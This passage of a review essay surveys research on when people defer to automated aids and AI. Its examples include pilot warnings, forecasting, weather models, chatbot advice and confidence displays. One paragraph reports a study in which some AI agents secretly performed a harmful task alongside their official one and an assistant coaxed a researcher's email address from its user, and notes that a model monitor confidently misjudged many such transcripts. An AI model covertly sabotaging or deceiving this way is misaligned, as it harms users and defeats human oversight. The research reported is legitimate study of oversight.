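| Terrain warnings | Gives many false warnings and some true ones | Ignores or disables them | An apparent improvement, even if crews also ignore true warnings |

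Experience with failures may explain much of the difference. A pilot who has never seen an aid fail has no reason to expect it to fail in strange weather, while one who hears a false "PULL UP" every week soon learns to doubt it. Consistent with this, Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people's reliance more strongly than good experience did. If this explanation is right, deference is most likely to rise with error in rare conditions, where people have had little chance to learn, and to fall where errors are frequent and obvious. No study has tested this by following the same pilots through repeated false warnings.

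The same crew can also show more than one pattern at once. After switching off the terrain warning because it sounds false alarms, pilots may keep using a navigation map that silently shows them in the wrong place because it depends on the same false position.

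## Do forecasters follow models more when outcomes are harder to predict?

A crew flying over open sea can tell at once that a terrain warning is false, but forecasters often wait weeks or months to learn how a prediction turned out. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the 70% estimate may still have been correct. Almost every numerical forecast is off by some amount, so measuring a model's average error makes more sense than counting how often it is wrong.

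A forecast can be hard because the outcome is partly random. For example, a shop's umbrella sales next March depend on weather that no person or model can yet predict. A forecast can also be hard because the event is unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a heatwave hotter than any on record. Randomness limits the accuracy of every person and model, but an unprecedented event may be harder to forecast for one model than for another, or for a model than for a person.

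### Why people reject good algorithms when outcomes are random

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that people turn away from algorithms in unpredictable domains because they have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, meaning that the first units of error bother them more than later ones. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12 (Chicago Booth, *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*). People who feel this way will risk some very bad forecasts for a better chance of a near-perfect one.

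Suppose a baker predicts her daily sales, and her regret about an error grows with its square root, so that missing by 4 feels only twice as bad as missing by 1. Sales of plain bread are steady. An algorithm misses by 1 loaf every day, while the baker is exactly right on half the days and off by 9 on the others. Sales of a seasonal cake swing widely. The algorithm forecasts the middle of the range and misses by 16 every day, while the baker makes bolder guesses that are exactly right on half the days and off by 36 on the others.

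| | Algorithm's average error | Baker's average error | Average regret with the algorithm | Average regret with her own guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bread | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Seasonal cake | 16 | 18 | 4 | 3 |

The algorithm has the smaller average error for both products, but the baker would use it only for bread. Over 100 days, her own cake forecasts would miss by 200 more cakes in total than the algorithm's. Her choice would make sense in a competition that rewarded only exact answers, but it loses her money if every unsold or missing cake costs the same.

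Dietvorst and Bharti tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. In one experiment that Chicago Booth describes, people paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other studies, participants made forecasts in more or less uncertain settings and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, outcomes either followed an equation or were random. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but it still produced fewer perfect forecasts as uncertainty rose. Participants then became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

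Deference therefore fell as the algorithm's errors grew, so the reliance-error covariance was negative. Relying less on the algorithm could only make the participants' forecasts worse, because the AI advantage never became negative: nobody could expect to beat the algorithm. An auditor might nonetheless mistake the negative covariance for healthy caution. The loss in accuracy is small when outcomes are almost pure chance, because then no method does much better than another. It is larger in fields such as medicine or stock control, where much is unpredictable but a good algorithm still finds a useful pattern. Dietvorst and Bharti don't expect better technology to solve the problem, since even a perfect method can't make a random outcome predictable.

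These participants had to choose one method or the other. Forecasters at work often see the model's figure and can move partway towards it, which may make them less likely to reject it outright.

### Hard questions that have a knowable answer

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments, with about 1,500 participants, in which people moved further towards an algorithm's advice on harder tasks. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice and then estimated again. Each person saw five easy and five hard photographs, with crowds of between 15 and 5,000. The easy photographs were enlarged corners of the hard ones, so they differed mainly in the number of people to count. The advice was labelled as either the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people,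 but the figures were the same under both labels.

In the first experiment, people moved about 15 percentage points further towards the advice on hard photographs than on easy ones, whichever label the advice had. The algorithm label added almost 4 points to this increase, and the figure was nearly the same in the later experiments. Participants were also less confident and less accurate on the hard photographs, which fits Lee and Moray's account of trust and self-confidence.

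In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct, so moving further towards it could only help. In the third, half of the advice was wrong, giving twice the true number. On easy photographs, people gave correct algorithmic advice about 15 points more weight than wrong advice. The published estimates imply that this gap shrank to roughly zero on hard photographs, although Bogert and colleagues don't state this. This is probably because anyone can see that a photograph of 15 people does not contain 30, but few can tell a crowd of 5,000 from one of 10,000.

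People deferred more on hard photographs and could no longer tell good advice from bad. If a real counting program made more errors on large crowds, people who behaved this way would accept many of those errors. In this study, however, the researchers chose the errors.

*Adapting to the algorithm* reports similar behaviour when people knew more about the algorithm. After learning how accurate it was and getting feedback on their own answers, most participants asked for its help on harder items and ignored or overruled it on easier ones.

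Counting a crowd in a photograph differs from forecasting next quarter's sales because the photograph already contains the answer. A patient person could count 5,000 heads, and a good program could do it in seconds. A larger crowd is harder for a person to estimate at a glance but need not be much harder for a program to count, so people have good reason to defer more. But when an outcome is random, the program is also less likely to get it exactly right.

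The same habit may explain both sets of results. If people choose whichever method seems most likely to give a near-perfect answer, they will use an algorithm to estimate the size of a large crowd, because they are unlikely to get close themselves and the algorithm seems likely to. When the outcome is random, they will avoid the algorithm because it also seems unlikely to get close, while a lucky guess still seems possible. None of these experiments tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds of task.

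### Forecasters working with real models

Real forecasting questions mix random outcomes with facts that a diligent person could find out. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) studied volunteers who spent about seven months predicting quantities such as the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar. All of them saw charts of past data, and a randomly chosen group also saw forecasts from a statistical model that extended each series from its own past values. The researchers used the other volunteers' forecasts to estimate what this group would have predicted without the model.

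On average, the volunteers gave the model 14% of the weight in their forecasts and their own view 86%. The researchers then looked at which features went with a higher or lower weight on the model. The figures below show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, a fairly large but not extreme difference.

| Feature of the question or model | Change in the weight given to the model |
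|---|---|
| Unaided forecasters turned out to be less accurate | Down about 2 points |
| Unaided forecasters disagreed more | Up 1 to 2 points, weak evidence |
| The model beat a larger share of unaided forecasters | Up about 3 points |
| The model had been more accurate on past questions | Up about 2 points |

In their discussion, Abeliuk and colleagues write that the volunteer forecasters took the model's advice when the task was difficult, but their own estimates suggest the volunteers followed it slightly less on difficult questions. This may be partly because of how they defined difficulty. A question counted as difficult if unaided forecasters turned out to be far off, which nobody could know until the result came in. Disagreement among forecasters is closer to the uncertainty people feel at the time, and when disagreement was higher, the volunteers relied slightly more on the model,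 if anything.

The result for questions where the model beat more people is encouraging, because it suggests that the volunteers relied on the model somewhat more when it had a larger advantage. The more skilled half gave the model about 5 points more weight where it was more helpful. The increase for the less skilled half was 1.5 points and could have been due to chance. The volunteers also responded to the model's record, which suggests that they relied on it less as its errors built up. But the study doesn't report how reliance varied with the model's error on each question, so it can't show whether they tended to rely on it more or less when its error was larger.

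In a simulation based on these results, relying more on models with good records improved accuracy on questions where the model beat most people, but losses on the other questions roughly cancelled the gain.

#### Forecasting with a chatbot

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people a language model to consult while they answered six forecasting questions in November 2023. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The control group used a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's errors by roughly a quarter compared with the control group.

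A small group of participants had rated two questions as the hardest, one about migrants arriving in Europe by sea and one about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. The good assistant reduced errors by 0.25 units on the easier questions and by 0.14 on the harder ones, where a unit is the typical spread of errors in the control group. This difference was not quite statistically significant. Many people had also misunderstood the Bitcoin question, and some may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. When the researchers left that question out, the good assistant seemed to help more on the remaining hard question than on the easier ones, while the biased assistant helped significantly less on the hard question than on the easier ones.

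That analysis leaves only one hard question, the one about migration. When the researchers asked the biased assistant directly for a forecast, its figure was almost six times the true number. Yet people who used it had an average error of 0.68 on this question, close to the control group's 0.71, while those with the good assistant had an error of 0.34. So most people with the biased assistant seem not to have adopted a figure close to that forecast. They may have noticed that it was implausible, or the assistant may have given them a better answer during the conversation. The researchers also trimmed the most extreme errors, which could have hidden some people who accepted a very inaccurate forecast.

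The trial measured accuracy, not how far people moved towards the advice, so it can't show whether they deferred more on hard questions. It shows that an assistant whose own forecasts are poor can still be useful to talk to, much as Riedl and Weidmann found with weaker chatbots.

### Weather that breaks records

Record-breaking weather is a good test of how models handle unprecedented events, because the models' training data and the outcomes are both well documented. In April 2026, forecasting such weather seemed to be a clear weakness of AI. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models with HRES, the European weather centre ECMWF's model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. They examined places and times in 2020 when heat, cold or wind was more extreme than any value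 from 1979 to 2017 for that place and month. Heat alone accounted for 162,751 cases, many from neighbouring places in the same heatwave.

The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking events at nearly every forecast range. In record heat, the AI models forecast temperatures that were too low, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the models' forecasts and attribute it to a structural difficulty with conditions outside the training data.

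Other researchers think the comparison was unfair. Each of these AI models gives a single forecast and is trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 41°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C. The average is 40°C, which is 2 degrees too low if the record is broken and 2 degrees too high if it isn't. Anyone who checks only the record-breaking days will conclude that the model underestimates heat, even though 40°C is the correct average. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it can forecast 42°C.

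Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they also compared the models on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record. HRES still did better. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tested the same three AI models and found that two of them, GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. Its method made the forecasts comparable before measuring how informative each one was.

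Newer AI systems avoid much of the dispute by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that covers the range of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of these systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. For each ensemble, they counted the heat records that were hotter than every forecast, so that a forecaster using it would have had no warning of such heat.

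| Ensemble | Share of heat records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|
| Physics-based, unadjusted | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% |

The statistical correction reduced the number of records the physics-based ensemble missed to about the same level as the AI systems, but it also made the ensemble predict nearly 40% more records than occurred. The two AI systems predicted close to the right number.

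*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on forecasts from two to ten days ahead. The AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records in almost every comparison, and their lead on heat grew as records were broken by larger margins. For wind, their lead shrank with larger margins and with forecasts further ahead. The ranking of the older single-forecast models could also reverse when only the dataset used as the truth changed.

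On balance, the later work favours the AI ensembles for record heat and cold, where they have usually remained more accurate than the physics-based alternative. It does not show that they are as accurate on record-breaking days as on ordinary ones. A forecaster can therefore do well to follow an AI model on an out-of-distribution event even if the event is hard for the model to predict.

None of these four studies included human forecasters, so they can't show whether people rely on AI guidance more or less when a record is likely. Either seems possible, since a meteorologist may distrust a predicted temperature that the region has never reached, or may rely on the model because there is no past event to compare it with. A meteorologist who ignored an AI ensemble during a heatwave after reading the April findings would probably have discarded the better forecast.

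### When professionals and bots are level

Overriding a model is fairly safe while people forecast better than machines, as they did until recently on the forecasting platform Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between ten of the platform's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is a statistical tie. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on a separate set of questions in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

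Ignoring the bots in 2025 would usually have made a professional forecaster more accurate. Doing so now would improve a professional's accuracy by almost nothing on average, and would probably make someone less skilled than these professionals less accurate. The choice of bot still matters, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

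*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithms less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. But the better forecasters among Abeliuk's volunteers gave the model more weight than the others did.

Although the two teams tied on average, the gap between them varied from one question to the next. Wilson notes that the professionals' lead was small compared with this variation. A forecaster who knew in advance which questions suited the bots could beat both teams, but the contest scored the teams separately, so we can't tell from its results whether anyone has this ability.

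Forecasters who can't tell which questions bots forecast better can expect a better score from averaging their forecast with the bot's than from choosing one of the two at random. Suppose a professional gives an event a 60% chance and an equally good bot gives it 80%. A common score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event happens, the professional scores 0.16 and the bot 0.04, an average of 0.10, while a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and 0.64, an average of 0.50, while the forecast of 70% scores 0.49. The averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the average of the two separate scores, and the benefit grows as the forecasts move further apart.

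## Do people defer to language models when the models are most often wrong?

A forecaster can settle on a figure between their own and a bot's, but a language model usually answers in sentences, and its user often has to accept the answer or look for another. Researchers have so far measured only parts of the link between how often people accept a model's answers and how often those answers are wrong.

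### Following a model that is unsure

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues came closest to answering this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, because they studied the questions on which a model had the least confidence. The questions covered science, logic puzzles, long stories, hard-to-find facts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may have been deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, rating its confidence each time, and the researchers took its most common answer as its final one. They then selected the questions with the lowest confidence, about a tenth of those from most sources. Some people saw the model's two most likely answers to these questions, each with a short explanation, while others answered without the suggestions.

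| | All test questions (952) | Low-confidence questions (122) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| One person without suggestions | 43.5% | 28.4% |
| AI advantage | +25.4 points | +9.3 points |
| One person with two suggestions | Not tested | 38.3% |

The model was right little more than half as often on the low-confidence questions as on the whole set. Its advantage over a single person shrank but did not disappear, so deferring to it still made sense on average. People who saw the suggestions scored ten points higher than people who did not, and about the same as the model. However, participants without suggestions could search the web and even consult other AI tools, provided they did not rely on them entirely, so the comparison is not purely between people and a machine.

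People with the suggestions did not always copy the model. Someone who gave its final answer every time would have got 46 of the 122 questions right. On average, people got about 28 of those 46 right, plus about 19 of the 76 the model got wrong. They therefore gained about as many correct answers as they lost by departing from the model's answer.

People adopted one of the model's two suggestions in 77% of their answers when the model's final answer was right and in 61% when it was wrong. But 22% of the answers adopted when it was wrong were correct, so people followed bad advice in only about 48% of their answers in those cases. A suggestion could be right even when the model's final answer was wrong, especially since the model could search the web and run code while preparing the suggestions. Some of the people who adopted a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake alone.

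People who rejected the suggestions on these questions were right only 28.9% of the time, so rejecting bad advice usually did not lead them to the correct answer.

The suggestions also made it less useful to ask several people. Without suggestions, a vote among three people raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%, because two people could outvote the third's mistake. With suggestions, a vote raised accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%, probably because all three people had seen the same suggestions and tended to make the same mistakes. An organisation that adds a second and third reviewer may gain little if all of them read the AI's answer first.

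Nobody saw suggestions for the questions on which the model was confident, so these following rates can't be compared with rates on those questions. People may follow the model more or less often there, so the covariance between reliance and error could be positive or negative. The experiment does show that people can defer heavily to a model on questions where it is near its weakest and still do better than they would have without it.

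### Why handing over uncertain questions gained so little

If a model can report low confidence, an organisation could send those questions to people and let the model answer the rest. Xu and colleagues tried several versions of this confidence-based routing on the full set of test questions, using votes among three people who had not seen the suggestions. The best versions, which also took the people's confidence into account, raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers in 952. The experiment was much too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

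Part of the reason is that there was little to gain. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect system for choosing between their answers would have beaten the model alone by only 8.9 points. People also did no better than the model on its 122 low-confidence questions. Votes among unaided people gave 43 correct answers and the model gave 46, so handing all of these questions to people would have lost three correct answers.

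Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model could still have done better on that group, getting 65 of the 122 questions right. The low-confidence questions were hard for the model, but choosing well also requires knowing which of them are easier for people.

The model's confidence was least useful on the transcripts of possible deception. On average, it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so adjusting the scores could not have separated the two. In one set of transcripts, some AI agents had secretly carried out a harmful task alongside their official one. The model misjudged about 40% of these transcripts but remained highly confident.

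People could have helped with some of those errors. They were better at noticing behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting a wrong amount in a routine payment. In another set, people caught an assistant that was coaxing a researcher's email address out of its user, and the model caught suspicious links. But a routing system that relies on the model's confidence won't send people a transcript that the model has confidently misjudged. Across all the questions and versions, the model supplied between 93% and 99% of the final answers.

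Experts might have added more than these participants, who were members of the public with experience of checking facts and testing AI. They had little chance of answering graduate-level chemistry questions correctly. Xu and colleagues also used only one model, and with a stronger one there would probably be even fewer questions that people can answer but the model can't.

### How fluent answers hide uncertainty

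Users often can't see a model's confidence and have to judge it from the wording of the answer, which may be just as fluent when the model is close to guessing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". They then showed people the question with the model's answer and explanation, but not these probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

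People usually overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions spread fairly evenly across high and low model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 55% of the time. This may partly explain the overestimates, since someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high.

The choice of questions explains less of a second result. The models' internal confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, little better than chance. The models' internal confidence was therefore a useful signal of which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of that information did not reach the reader.

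One explanation in the study shows how this can happen. The model stated its answer to a physics question, gave a few sentences of reasoning and then restated the answer. A reader couldn't tell from that format whether the model gave the answer a probability of 95% or 45%.

Longer explanations made the problem slightly worse. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations from GPT-3.5, an older model, typically had 115 words, and short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. Readers may take the extra detail as a sign of knowledge, although a model can write a detailed argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

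In these ratings, people were slightly less confident in wrong answers than in right ones. If they rely on answers in proportion to their confidence, they will rely on a model slightly less where it makes more errors. But the drop in confidence is so small that they would still accept most of the additional errors. The study used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all now old, and newer models may express uncertainty differently.

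People did respond to the wording. Explanations that began "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, and those that began "I am somewhat sure" lowered it less. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

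Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than the model's. Most participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning can tell users that an answer is doubtful, but they still need a way to find a better one.

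Asking the model again is an easy but weak way to check its answer, because a second reply from the same model is not independent evidence and may be as fluent as the first. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. They had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies. Some of the people with more of these errors in their work had hesitated over a reply and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the answer. People with fewer of the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. The study can't show that these habits caused the difference, since careful people may also know more.

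### Advice that is wrong by design

Two sets of experiments show how people behave when a language model is wrong much more often than usual. In both, the researchers decided when the model would be wrong.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People rarely write about such details online, so a model trained mostly on text has little chance to learn them. The chatbot in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

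In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong in a later experiment where people saw the advice without asking for it, as they now do with AI summaries above search results.

Three later experiments also recorded how many answers were correct. Among participants offered no reward for accuracy, those without the chatbot answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with it 9.2%. So with the chatbot available, people lost at least two-thirds of the correct answers they would have given on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rating rose from about 30 out of 100 without the chatbot to 76 with it.

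Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. If a chatbot has correctly answered 90 of a film fan's 100 questions, accepting its answers has been a good habit. If a researcher then picks six questions from the ten it got wrong, the same habit produces six wrong answers, although the fan has not become more trusting. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the study's questions on three leading models, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

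The choice of questions therefore limits what the experiments can show about everyday use. The experiments show that people did not recognise these failures from the answers themselves, and that having an answer to hand makes people much less likely to admit ignorance. They don't show how common such failures are, and they include no comparison with questions the model usually got right. According to the paper, "I don't know" answers might or might not fall as sharply when the advice is reliable.

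Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, made this comparison by varying whether the advice was right. They used seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents as the price of the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle.

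The first of three studies had 359 participants. Those who had the chatbot consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when its advice was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person uses the AI as a tool but keeps thinking about the problem. However, they recorded people's answers, not how much people scrutinised the advice, so someone who thought hard and found the chatbot's explanation convincing would also count as having surrendered.

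The 80% greatly overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes people who would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all the puzzles, including those on which people never opened the chat. If it affected only the people who did open it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points, which is still a serious loss.

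The chatbot's advice was right about half the time, which made it slightly more accurate than the average participant. People with the chatbot therefore solved roughly 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it. But their confidence rose by nearly 12 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. Their confidence also did not clearly fall when more of the advice had been wrong. Similarly, people who watched a diagram tool fail more often lowered their bids for it only slightly.

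### What a time limit changed

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to make people rely on the chatbot more. In their second study, 485 people solved the puzzles with either a 30-second countdown or no time limit. The countdown made the puzzles harder. On one puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Yet people opened the chat slightly less often with the countdown, on 50% of puzzles compared with 54% without it.

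This table shows how often people in all three studies followed the chatbot's advice after consulting it. The third study tested rewards and feedback instead of a time limit.

| Study and group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 92.7% | 79.8% | +12.9 points |
| Second study, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | +5.7 points |
| Second study, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
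| Third study, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | +7.6 points |
| Third study, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | +34.5 points |

Hurried people followed wrong advice no more often than people with unlimited time, but they followed right advice less often, perhaps partly because some ran out of time before typing it in. Typing a question to a chatbot and reading the reply takes much of the 30 seconds, so the countdown made the advice harder to use as well as worsening people's own thinking. In the face-matching experiment on time pressure, by contrast, people had unlimited time to consider the system's answer.

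The change in the last column suggests that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong under the countdown, though it was not statistically significant. A combined analysis of the three studies gives some support to this. When people had consulted the chatbot and its advice was wrong, those under time pressure replaced it with the correct answer 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than others. They were also more likely to reject the advice but still answer incorrectly. The result only narrowly reached significance, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to very large.

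So a deadline probably makes a language model's errors more harmful mainly by making people less able to correct them. These studies provide little evidence that deadlines make people consult the model more.

### Rewards and feedback

People in experiments may accept wrong answers because they have little to lose. In three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid half the participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. These are the results of the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question and let them choose whether to consult the chatbot.

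| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no payments | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, with payments | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no payments | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, with payments | 27% | 16% |

The payments helped a little. People consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payments, and they gave more correct answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without the chatbot. By these figures, people with the chatbot lost about 6 cents per question and people without it lost about half a cent, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

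Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the chatbot would make payments less effective at getting people to admit ignorance, but none of the three experiments clearly showed this. Payments increased "I don't know" answers by broadly similar amounts with and without the chatbot, though people with the chatbot gave far fewer such answers to begin with. The researchers conclude that access to AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to use it. The payments were small, and larger ones might close more of the gap.

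Because the film advice was almost always wrong, anyone who became more suspicious of all advice would have seemed to improve. In Shaw and Nave's third study, half of the advice was right, so the results can distinguish suspicion from better judgement. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance of $20 more for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often. Their case-level discrimination was therefore much higher, at about 35 points compared with 8.

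The study changed the reward and the feedback together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The small effect of payments alone in the film experiments suggests that feedback produced much of the effect, though the tasks were very different. Someone who has just learned that the chatbot failed on an easy-looking puzzle has a reason to check the next one. A careful person can also solve these puzzles with a little arithmetic, but care won't help someone name the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen.

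Wrong advice still did harm even when people had rewards and feedback. They were right 45.5% of the time on puzzles where the chatbot could mislead them, compared with 64.2% on the puzzle they had to solve alone. Most users of language models get much less feedback. A traveller who asks about visa rules may not learn of a mistake until the border, and someone who asks about a minor point of history may never learn of one.

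### Questions with no single right answer

People also ask language models for judgements with no single right answer, such as which of two reasonable readings of some data to put in a report. Anthropic's October 2026 trial tested deference on such questions. Fifty analysts worked with AI agents, each randomly assigned to lean towards a particular answer. Where no single answer was right, the analysts chose the one their agent leaned towards 86% of the time.

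Each agent's lean was chosen at random, so the merits of the answers can't explain such a high figure. If a question had two equally defensible answers, analysts who ignored their agents would have matched the lean about half the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that people defer to an AI when the choice is ambiguous. Lee and Moray's account of trust and self-confidence would predict this for people with no firm view of their own.

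An analyst who adopts an AI agent's choice between two defensible answers has not made a mistake, so such cases cannot show whether people defer more when the AI is wrong. The harm, if there is any, would appear only across many decisions. If every analyst in an organisation used an agent with the same lean, their reports would agree far more than the evidence justified, and a manager could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

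## Which oversight designs weaken the link?

An organisation can reduce accepted errors by lowering the AI's error rate in conditions where it makes more mistakes, lowering people's reliance on it there, or helping people tell right advice from wrong. In the earlier worked example, where reliance and the AI error rate both rise on unfamiliar cases, accepted errors make up 7.5% of all cases. Halving the error rate on unfamiliar cases would cut that share to about 5%. Lowering reliance on those cases to the routine rate of 60% would cut it to 6%. Helping people judge individual answers better would also reduce it, even if they followed the AI just as often overall.

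Improving the model is the most direct remedy, but a hospital or airline that buys its software usually can't retrain it. Most of the designs that researchers have tested change what people see or do instead of changing the model. These designs all risk teaching people to resist right advice as well as wrong advice.

### Showing confidence as it changes

A live confidence display gives people a reason to doubt the AI when it is weak. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested one on 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other 15 saw its continually updated confidence.

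The pilots with the live display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Reversing matters because the right response to a wing stall makes a tail stall worse. A pilot who reverses may already have followed the bad advice, so the display may have worked partly by helping pilots correct mistakes sooner, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of how often they followed bad advice.

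The display can help only if the confidence it shows falls when accuracy does. The AI in the worked example is right 90% of the time overall, so a display that always read 90% would be perfectly calibrated on average but would not help users tell when to be careful. Turbulence seemed to make the prototype icing system overestimate the effect of ice, and a network that treated a larger effect as stronger evidence of ice would even become more confident as it became less accurate.

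Showing people a confident AI prediction can also reduce their effort, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. A model's confident errors would then get the least checking. Overall, though, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight. This may be why Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found signs that exaggerating a well-calibrated AI's confidence can improve joint performance. Exaggeration could correct for people's general reluctance to rely on AI, but it would do harm where the AI had lost its advantage.

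Even accurate confidence figures can be hard to use. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) argue that how well an AI's confidence aligns with a person's confidence in their own predictions limits how much a rational person can benefit from seeing it. People can also misread signals used in place of a confidence figure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the participants who followed the AI more when its two assessments of a car agreed did not change their decisions when they saw the assessments conflict. The paper suggests showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

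### Flagging unusual cases

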